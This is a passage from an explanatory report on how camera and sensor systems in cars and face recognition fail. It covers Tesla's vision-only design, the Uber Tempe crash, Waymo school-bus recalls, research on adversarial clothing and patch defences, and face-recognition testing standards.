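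Tesla defends relying on cameras alone by arguing that adding a second sensor can make a good one worse. Ordinary car radar has low resolution and can confuse a stationary vehicle with a bridge or a metal sign. When radar and camera disagree, the software has to choose which reading to use. Musk wrote to the editor of Electrek that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", as Electrek reported in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He expected pure vision to be safer than vision with radar.

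An invented example shows what the two sides are arguing about. Suppose that in glare a camera misses 20% of the vehicles ahead and raises one false alarm every 10,000 km, while a radar misses 5% and raises ten. If their errors are independent, the result depends on the rule that combines them:

| Rule for braking | Vehicles missed | False alarms per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20% | 1 |
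| Either sensor reports a vehicle | 1% | 11 |
| Both sensors report a vehicle | 24% | Almost none |

Compared with the camera alone, the first combined rule removes nearly all the misses but makes the car brake for nothing 11 times as often. The second reduces false alarms but misses more vehicles. Musk's argument is strongest if the radar is noisy and the camera rarely fails, and weakest in the conditions NHTSA is investigating, where the camera fails often. Software can do better than either fixed rule by giving more weight to the radar when the camera's view is poor, but only if it detects that the view is poor.

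Musk also conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek answers that high-resolution radar is now widely available, so the original reason no longer applies. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how much the newer radar would add to Tesla's current cameras. Tesla's own remedy for glare is a way of processing the camera's signal that it calls direct photon counting. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that this eliminated the problem. NHTSA has asked which cars have it and whether it would have helped in each crash.

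Electrek infers that "Radar Saves Us" almost certainly contains Tesla's evidence that radar detects hazards cameras miss. The title makes that plausible, but the contents are not public. NHTSA has not published any analysis showing that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

### Pedestrians at night

The Tesla investigation mostly doesn't cover darkness alone, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition the vehicle can't clear for itself, and headlights can usually clear darkness. The best evidence on darkness comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It has studied automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, a much more common system than FSD.

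In 2022, the IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% in the dark under street lights, but she found no difference on unlit roads. The study used data from real crashes, but drivers who buy the system may differ from those who don't. Such differences are less likely to explain the contrast between lit and unlit roads, since the same drivers use both.

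IIHS then began testing cars at night on a track. More than half of the first 23 models earned either the lowest passing grade or no credit.

In a further IIHS experiment on pedestrian clothing, published in January 2025, researchers drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in plain clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips like those on road workers' uniforms. Over all the runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda hit it 88% of the time, and the Subaru hit it once.

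The reflective strips sit on the arms and legs so that a driver sees points of light moving as a person walks and recognises the person at once. They didn't help the Honda or the Mazda, and the researchers thought the strips had probably confused those cars' sensors. Road workers and cyclists who dress to be seen may therefore be harder for some cars to detect. Because the experiment tested complete cars, it is strong evidence about those three models but can't show which part of the software failed.

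The test also shows that a car with radar can perform far worse than one without it. The Subaru, which did best, relies on a pair of forward cameras, while the Honda and the Mazda combine a camera with radar. However, IIHS did not set out to compare sensors, and the three cars differ in many other ways.

### Detectors on degraded images

Track tests are slow and cover only a few conditions. Researchers can test many more by adding artificial blur, fog, snow or noise to photographs whose contents they already know. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied 15 kinds of degradation at five levels of severity. On street scenes, the average precision of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from about 36% on clean pictures to about 12% on degraded ones. On two collections of everyday photographs, detectors kept between 50% and 60% of their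 original score.

That is a large loss from changes that nobody designed to fool the detector. Newer detectors should do better, but a high score on clean images is still weak evidence of how well a detector will perform in fog.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 24 models locate objects in three dimensions under 27 kinds of degradation. The models used cameras, lidar or both. Camera-only models were extremely vulnerable to poor images, while models that combined the two sensors held up better. This is the most direct evidence here for adding a second sensor, but it applies to lidar, not to the ordinary car radar that Musk criticised.

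Both benchmarks test individual components, mostly on artificially degraded data. Adding an even grey haze to a picture with software doesn't reproduce the glare of a low sun through a dirty windscreen. The models also judged each scene without a tracker, which could have kept a record of vehicles detected before the fog thickened. The scores show which models are fragile, but they can't be used to estimate how often a car would crash.

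### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Extra sensors don't help if the software makes poor use of what they detect. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV with cameras, radar and lidar, was driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, though Gupta and Passerone count the crash as an example of unreliable vision.

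The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
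| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between nowhere and straight along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The software used an object's label to predict its movement. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as stationary. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

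The delay used up almost all the time available. The SUV was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away when its radar first detected her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 28 metres. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 23 metres were left.

Even then the SUV did not brake. To prevent needless emergency stops, Uber had programmed a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. After the pause, the SUV would brake hard if it could still avoid a collision, and otherwise would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

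Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that braking on, each with a different version of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that a simpler system already in the car could have saved her life.

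The safety board named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she looked up about a second before impact. The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

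Uber has sold its self-driving division, and the software is long out of use. The case remains the most thoroughly documented public example of how a wrong label can lead to a death, because the investigators had the car's record of each decision. Nothing comparable is public for the nine Tesla crashes, although NHTSA has asked for the video and data from each one.

### Robotaxis and school buses

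A vehicle can also detect an object correctly and still respond wrongly. In December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo, whose cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they had been driving past stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

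On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the extended stop arm while students were getting off nearby. The incident led NHTSA to investigate, and the agency describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on to clear the way. According to this account, the cars detected the bus and began to respond correctly, but they mispredicted what the bus would do and put the rule about keeping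 clear ahead of the rule about stopping.

The fault was in the software's priorities, so a better camera would not have fixed it. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way, and it finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The software update may not have fully fixed the problem. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo believed its cars now behaved better than human drivers around school buses and refused the district's request to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

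One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account from video evidence.

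The software evidently could not interpret the signals with confidence, so perception may have played some part, but stopping and requesting human help was a safe response. The human's answer then led the car to pass the bus illegally. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers but is a poor excuse for a car whose maker had just issued a recall over the same behaviour. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

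In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools have documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also notes that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo's reply is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation. NHTSA has not established why the later incidents happened or whether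 the fix failed.

Waymo's other recalls are harder to assign to vision or planning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes collisions with chains and gates to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded". Other Waymo cars could drive at speed into motorway construction zones, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

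A company can sometimes reduce the danger before it knows how to fix the software. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Waymo can do this because it owns the cars and decides when they run. The driver of a privately owned Tesla makes that decision, and may have only a few seconds to make it in sudden glare or fog.

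## Which defences have held up under testing?

Unlike fog, an attacker can learn how a defence works and design a new pattern to get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of 20 years of research (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), lists best practices for testing a defence, including using strong adaptive attacks and reporting accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images.

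### Clothes that beat nine defences

A test with printed clothes shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people turning in circles while wearing shirts and trousers with computed patterns. They designed the sets of clothes to fool different versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, then tried every set against nine defences. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the person.

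| Defence | Clothes designed for the undefended detector | Clothes designed for the detector trained on attacked images | Clothes designed for three versions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Training on attacked images | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| LGS, which smooths areas of sharp detail | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| IDBD, which masks unusually complex areas | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
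| Jedi, which finds patches and paints over them | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |

Clothes designed for the detector trained on attacked images hid the wearer 14 times as often as the first set of clothes did. Testing only the first set would have made this training look like an excellent defence.

The last set of clothes hid the wearer from all nine defences in at least 64.8% of frames, although its designers had used only two of them. So an attacker may not need to know exactly which defence a camera uses. The clothes also cover much more of the body than the patches most of these defences were built to stop. In a digital test, one defence still helped against a normal-sized patch designed to beat it, but lost its advantage when the patch's sides were 1.5 times as long.

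### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, software computes an attack on each training image and then adjusts the network to give the right answer despite the attack. In symbols,

θ̂ = the settings θ that minimise E[ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

- x is a training image and y is the correct answer for it.
- δ is a change to the image, within limits that the designer chooses.
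- f(x + δ; θ) is the network's output for the changed image.
- L is the size of the error, and E is the average over the training images.

The defence in the clothes test trained the detector only against faint noise, which changed each pixel by at most 1.6% of its range. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the clothes study, combined this noise with patches in *PBCAT*. Their method places a square patch on an object, divides it into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half that most affect the detector's error. The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision for people when the attacker had full knowledge of each model.

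| Attack | No defence | Training on faint noise | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Printed patch | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| Clothes with a repeating pattern | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| Clothes that resemble camouflage | 0.3% | 39.6% | 56.4% |

Training on whole square patches, without the noise, gave an average precision of only 35.4% against the printed patch, slightly worse than no defence.

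Training with PBCAT lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.8 points, and it adds no computation once the detector is running. Training takes about as much computation as usual because the software uses each calculation both to build the attack and to adjust the network. The benefit depends on the detector. DN-DETR, a transformer-based model, reached an average precision of only 16.8% against the repeating pattern when trained with PBCAT.

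All these figures come from digital tests. Li and colleagues also ran PBCAT on four videos of people in real printed clothes and found that it detected them in most frames, but did not report a detection rate. They argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually get weaker when printed. Attacks may get weaker on average, but Jedi had the best digital score of the nine defences against the last set of clothes and came only fifth when people wore them.

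PBCAT's results may also be too optimistic because the clothes study used a stronger attack, whose pattern did not have to repeat or resemble camouflage. In digital tests, that attack cut the noise-trained detector's average precision to 6.0%, far below the 30.5% and 39.6% in the table. Neither team tested PBCAT against it.

### Finding and masking the patch

Another approach is to search each image for a suspicious area and black it out before the detector runs. This doesn't require retraining the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine such defences on 11 detectors. Patches had reduced the average precision for people to 31%, and the three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%. NutNet took less than a tenth of a second per image, but PAD took about 30 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car.

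The patches in that comparison were designed for undefended detectors. When the researchers designed patches against the defences, they easily bypassed one called SAC. Smoother patches got past LGS, which looks for sharp changes between pixels. PAD held up best. The researchers attribute this to its complex image model, which makes gradients hard for an attacker to compute. This is weak reassurance, because an effective patch may exist even if the attack fails to find it.

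PAD also did worse than expected in a test with printed patches because it sometimes misidentified people as patches and masked them, so the detector missed those people.

These defences also depend on which patches their designers had collected. SAC's average precision against one unfamiliar type of patch rose from 4% to 71% after the team retrained it on a wider collection that still excluded that type. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18% to 22%. Clothes are even harder to defend against. In Li and colleagues' tests with informed attackers, every defence that works by detecting patches had an average precision below 5% against both kinds of clothing.

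### Proving that no patch can work

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size, whatever is printed on it, can change the model's answer. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser, a 2022 method, to photographs of German road signs.

Suppose a picture of a stop sign is 32 pixels wide and the patch is at most 5 pixels square. The defence uses square masks 9 pixels wide, with a new one starting every 5 pixels, so they cover columns 1–9, 6–14, 11–19 and so on. A patch on columns 8–12 lies inside the mask over columns 6–14. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks. The software then works as follows:

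1. It classifies the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask in turn. If the minority answer never changes, the software returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the majority answer.

The proof requires the classifier to output "stop" for the clean picture under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, a total of 666 checks. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask, A, hides it completely. With A in place, alone or with a second mask, the picture is identical to the clean one under the same masks, so the classifier still outputs "stop".

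If all 36 answers agree, they must agree on "stop". If they disagree, a wrong minority answer can't pass the check in step 2, because adding A changes it to "stop". If "stop" is the minority answer, A passes the check. If "stop" is the majority answer, the software returns it in step 3.

With an ordinary classifier, only 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures passed all 666 checks required for certification. The main problem was that a mask over the centre can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on masked pictures, which raised the certified share to 60.0%.

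For 60% of the pictures, no single square patch covering up to 2.4% of the image can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The other 40% have no guarantee. The proof also doesn't cover two separate patches, a larger patch or a detector that never finds the sign.

The defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures of signs from 99.2% to 93.7%, so errors rose from 8 to 63 per 1,000 signs. On pictures with digital patches designed to fool undefended models, it raised accuracy from 76.6% to 85.7%. On these figures, it would reduce total errors only if more than about 38% of signs had a patch. It also has to classify each sign between 36 and 666 times.

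The 666 checks require a clean picture and its correct label. A tester can therefore run them in advance, but a car can't use them to find out whether the sign ahead is protected. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this problem and describes itself as the first masking defence to certify the correct answer for pictures that already contain a patch. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

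Object detectors are harder to certify because they have to find objects as well as name them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, the first provable defence against patches that hide objects. It raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that the ordinary detector missed, but a person or another system must decide how to respond. In the comparison of patch defences, DetectorGuard and another certified method, ObjectSeeker, raised one detector's average precision from 32% to about 69%, while NutNet reached 87%. But the patch in that test was not designed to beat any of the defences, which favours methods without a guarantee.

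### A detector that changes with every frame

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tried to deny the attacker a fixed target. For each video frame, a small network uses random numbers to adjust a standard detector slightly, producing ten different versions. The same random numbers determine how pixels are shuffled within small blocks of the image before each version runs. The versions are trained to cope with this shuffling. An attacker can study the whole system but can't know the random numbers in advance.

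A patch rarely fools all ten versions equally, so AdROD treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that something may be hiding an object. It keeps the confident detections and the weak ones with the most disagreement, then merges them with the standard detector's results. AdROD was trained only on ordinary images, so it doesn't depend on a collection of known patches.

The table shows how often a digital patch made the detector miss, mislabel or misplace a stop sign.

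| What the attacker knew | Standard detector | AdROD |
|---|---|---|
| Only the standard detector | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Also some earlier versions | 62.5% | 24.1% |
| Also the network that makes the versions | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| All of these | 62.8% | 24.5% |

Knowing the defence therefore helped the attacker only slightly. Wu and colleagues also designed patches to make the versions agree with each other, but these were less successful.

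The attackers in the last three rows designed their patches on two generated versions at a time. When they used ten, their success rate fell to between 15% and 18% against AdROD, but it also fell to between 22% and 33% against the standard, undefended detector. The drop against the undefended detector suggests that the search failed to find a good pattern, and an attacker with more computing time might find one.

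AdROD's loss on clean images is small. Its average precision across all types of object was 54.1%, compared with 56.2% for the standard detector.

Outdoors, the team drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch succeeded against the standard detector in every frame between eight and four metres away. Against AdROD, its success rate averaged 2.5% over the whole approach. In a third party's test at 20 km/h, AdROD reduced one patch's success rate from 76% to 31% and another's from 72% to 22%. The exact rates are consistent with samples of 29 and 32 frames, so these results are probably imprecise. The printed patches were designed without knowledge of AdROD, so only the digital tests measure how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

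Running ten versions takes about 13 times as long as running one. On a small computer designed for robots and vehicles, the frame rate fell from 67 to 5.4 per second. A car at 40 km/h then travels about two metres between frames. In a driving simulator, AdROD missed no stop signs at 40 km/h even when it ran at a reduced rate. A faster version switches on the defence only when an object vanishes abruptly for three frames. It runs at nearly full speed the rest of the time, but the defence never switches on if the patch hides the sign from the start.

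A detector trained specifically on stop signs with patches did about as well as AdROD against the same stop sign attack, with no extra computation. But attacks on cars fooled that detector more than half the time, compared with 25% to 29% for AdROD. AdROD's main limitation is that it defends only against attacks on real objects, not against fake signs, the kind of attack that has worked best on commercial cars.

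### Checking one frame or sensor against another

Software can also compare what it detects over time. A patch that works from one angle may fail a moment later, so a sign that disappears and reappears, or a vehicle that appears from nowhere, is suspicious. According to the 2025 review *SoK*, such checks work because many attacks can't produce a precise error continuously. But one attack avoids these checks by switching a projector on in short bursts, and attacks designed to fool a tracker have defeated it nearly every time.

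Sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors, can recover some objects that the camera misses, but attackers can deceive the other sensors too. According to *SoK*, lasers can both hide real objects from lidar and create false ones, and radio signals can do the same to radar. The review also describes a physical object designed to evade detection by camera and lidar at once. In another attack, researchers altered only the lidar data, in places where lidar influenced the combined result more than the camera did. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that they can reject false ones, but stronger attacks can still succeed.

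Sensors can also disagree, and each of the two braking rules compared earlier makes one kind of attack easier. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a real obstacle but only one to create a false one. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the reverse is true.

Many systems instead learn from data how to combine the sensors, and may come to rely mostly on one of them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs that combine a camera with radar. Two of the five were object detectors. Strong blur in the camera image cut their average precision by about a quarter, even though the radar data was intact, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%.

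Zhou and colleagues explain that detectors combining camera and radar usually find possible objects in the camera image first, then use only the radar points that fit them. This protects the car from false radar signals, but radar may be unable to recover an object the camera has missed. Adding radar, which Tesla decided against, would therefore do little for a car in fog if its software worked this way. The study didn't include a camera-only program for comparison, so it can't show how much the radar helped. The researchers recommend software that estimates each sensor's current reliability and adjusts its influence to match.

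*SoK* found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against sensor fusion. Published success rates may therefore overstate the danger to cars with several sensors, but there is little direct evidence of how much fusion protects them.

### Evidence from products in use

None of these studies tested adversarial training, patch masking, a certified defence or AdROD in a product on sale. The third-party test of AdROD came closest, but it used recordings from a vehicle-mounted camera, and AdROD did not control the vehicle. Manufacturers may use some of these methods without saying so.

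The evidence is better for two protections described earlier. Sign memory in commercial cars makes real signs harder to hide, and the results of companies' fake-face detectors vary widely with the type of fake. Sensor fusion is already common in driverless cars, but their safety record on ordinary roads is weak evidence of how well fusion would resist a deliberate attack.

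## How is face recognition tested, and what must it pass?

Most independent tests of face recognition are voluntary, and only some have a pass mark. NIST measures how well algorithms perform and publishes the results. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define how to run and report tests. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logging in without passwords, certifies products that stay within fixed error limits. A company needs these results only if a law or a customer requires them.

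### Submitting software to NIST

Developers submit their software to NIST, which runs it on pictures the developers have never seen, so it is hard to tune an algorithm to the test. NIST publishes the results under the developers' names but does not approve or reject products. Ngan and colleagues state that naming a product does not imply a recommendation.

NIST's 2023 test of fake-face detection covered only passive software, so its results don't cover products that use extra sensors or ask the user to move. Ngan and colleagues describe the 82 entries as prototypes, so a product on sale may behave differently from the version its maker submitted. Developers could prepare for the types of fake, which were public, but not for the specific pictures used in the test.

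### Standards without a pass mark

The main international standard for testing fake-face detection is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (second edition, 2023). It defines the error rates that NIST used and requires testers to analyse each kind of fake separately.

An example in the standard shows how an average detection rate can hide a serious weakness. Testers try ten kinds of fake on two products. The first catches every fake of nine kinds but none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The second catches 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets in every time. The standard therefore also defines an error rate for the most successful kind of fake at a given level of difficulty. If all ten kinds were equally difficult, that rate would be 100% for the first product and 15% for the second.

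ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so buyers who see a product advertised as "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" learn which method the laboratory used, but not how well the product did. ISO/IEC also warns that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the error rates. In an ordinary matching test, adding more people shouldn't change the error rates much, because the sample already represents the users. But no sample can represent every possible fake, since attackers can invent new ones.

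The current standard for morphs is ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks*, first published in August 2025. Its main measure, morphing attack potential, is how well a type of morph deceives one or more face recognition systems.

Suppose a tester makes 100 morphs with each of two programs and tries them at border gates from three vendors. With the first program, 60 morphs match both people at one vendor's gates, but only 5 do at all three vendors' gates. With the second, 40 match both people at all three. The second program is more useful to a criminal who doesn't know which vendor's gate he will face. According to the standard, this kind of evaluation is not a security evaluation.

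### One certification, step by step

The FIDO Alliance certifies remote identity checks, in which a customer provides the picture from an identity document and then takes a selfie, for example to open a bank account. An accredited laboratory tests the checks. The table gives the limits in version 4.1 of the Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the matching test | 25 | 100 |
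| Wrong person accepted | Under 1% | Under 0.033% |
| Right person rejected | Under 7% | Under 7% with a photographed document, under 5% with an electronic picture |
| People whose faces the laboratory fakes | 15 | 15 |
| Kinds of fake | 14 | 14 |
| Attempts with each kind | 150 | 150 |
| Most acceptances allowed for any one kind | 10 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| Most acceptances allowed in total | 84 of 2,100 | 84 of 2,100 |

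The laboratory makes 14 kinds of fake for each of the 15 people, or 210 fakes in all, and presents each one ten times. Six kinds must be simple enough for a layperson to make in a day, such as a printed photo, a photo on a phone screen or a basic deepfake. The other eight can take more skill and up to a week to make, and include paper masks and videos of the person. The laboratory must tailor four of these eight to the technology it is testing.

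A product that accepted ten attempts with each kind of fake would accept 140 in total and fail. But it could pass if it accepted one particular kind once in every 15 attempts. FIDO requires certified services to limit users to five tries, which would give an attacker with that fake a 29% chance of getting in if the tries were independent. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits, because a product close to them could fail by chance. Its separate certification for components of login devices is more lenient at the lower levels, allowing 22 acceptances in 150.

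Some products do far better than the limits require. The Level 1 certificate that the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued for iProov's Dynamic Liveness lists no accepted fakes and a false rejection rate of 0.14%. The certificate runs from July 2024 to January 2028, and deepfakes will probably become more convincing in that time.

FIDO's test leaves out several dangers. It excludes silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and the most sophisticated deepfakes, which FIDO puts in a harder category. The laboratory also sends the vendor its recipes and materials well in advance, so the test measures how the product handles fakes that its maker expected. The test of fakes counts only successful impersonation, not dodging. A comparison between demographic groups is optional and covers only false rejections, although the largest differences in the British police test were in false matches.

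### What zero successes can prove

A perfect score in a small test can be luck. If an attack has a true success rate of p and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with zero successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an attack fails in all 300 attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at most about 1%. An attack that works once in 100 tries would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. Testers call the shortcut for this limit, 3 divided by the number of attempts, the "rule of 3".

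| Attempts without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

The last row is too optimistic for iProov's product, even if the laboratory made all 2,100 attempts on it. An attacker would choose the most promising kind of fake, and the laboratory tried each kind only 150 times. Those 150 attempts used 15 different fakes, and ten tries with the same fake will often give the same result. If they always did, the laboratory would have only 15 independent results for each kind, and a perfect score would be compatible with attacks succeeding 18% of the time.

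FIDO's matching test has a similar weakness. At Level 1, 25 people make 300 different pairs. If the software confuses none of them, FIDO's rules conclude with 80% confidence that the false acceptance rate is below about 0.54%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit would be 1%. But each person belongs to 24 of the pairs, so the 300 results are not independent. FIDO partly makes up for the small sample by requiring vendors at this level to document their own tests showing a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 or lower.

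### Video fed into an app

FIDO certification does little to test protection against injection attacks. The vendor describes its protections in writing and the laboratory checks the document, but the laboratory doesn't have to attack the app. The FIDO Alliance says later versions of the certification may include such attacks.

CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from a European standards body, already provides a test method. It separates how an attacker gets data into the system from the false picture or video itself, because an app might detect a program imitating a camera but accept the same deepfake by another route. Evaluators rate attacks by the time, skill, equipment and knowledge they require, and use the rating to decide whether the product passes. CEN approved the specification for provisional use, initially for three years. SIS's *Biometric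 data injection attack detection* (2026), the version sold in Sweden, has the same scope.

The international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft. In early 2025, a member of the ISO committee expected the work to take three years, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. A separate proposal, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would cover tests of deepfake detectors.

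ETSI 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, already requires injection testing, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. In practice, only companies whose regulators or customers require the standard have to follow it.

### Rules for police

The United States has no general federal law on police face searches, so the rules depend on the state or city. Virginia's 2022 law allows police to use only software that has found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test on relevant pictures, with little variation between demographic groups.

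This pass mark is weaker than it looks because it sets no numerical limit on false matches, and lowering the match threshold makes the mark easier to meet. Virginia's law offers stronger protection later in the process by barring police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application.

Maryland's 2024 law allows police to count a match towards probable cause, but only with additional, independently obtained evidence. The federal judge in the Kentucky case took a similar view of the Constitution. It is hard to decide what counts as independent, since a witness may pick an innocent man from a lineup for the same reason the software did. Detroit's police accepted a stricter rule in 2024, when the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested. The police may not arrest someone based only on a face search and a photo lineup that follows directly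 from it.

When the Home Office opened a consultation on new rules in December 2025, Britain had no Act of Parliament specifically on police face recognition. Police forces relied on their common-law powers, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. The ruling obliges forces to look for bias but sets no maximum error rate. Each force must therefore judge for itself what threshold is acceptable, even if it knows that its software produces far more false matches for Black people.

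### Europe's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working lives. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They must also protect it against people who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, which the Act calls adversarial examples.

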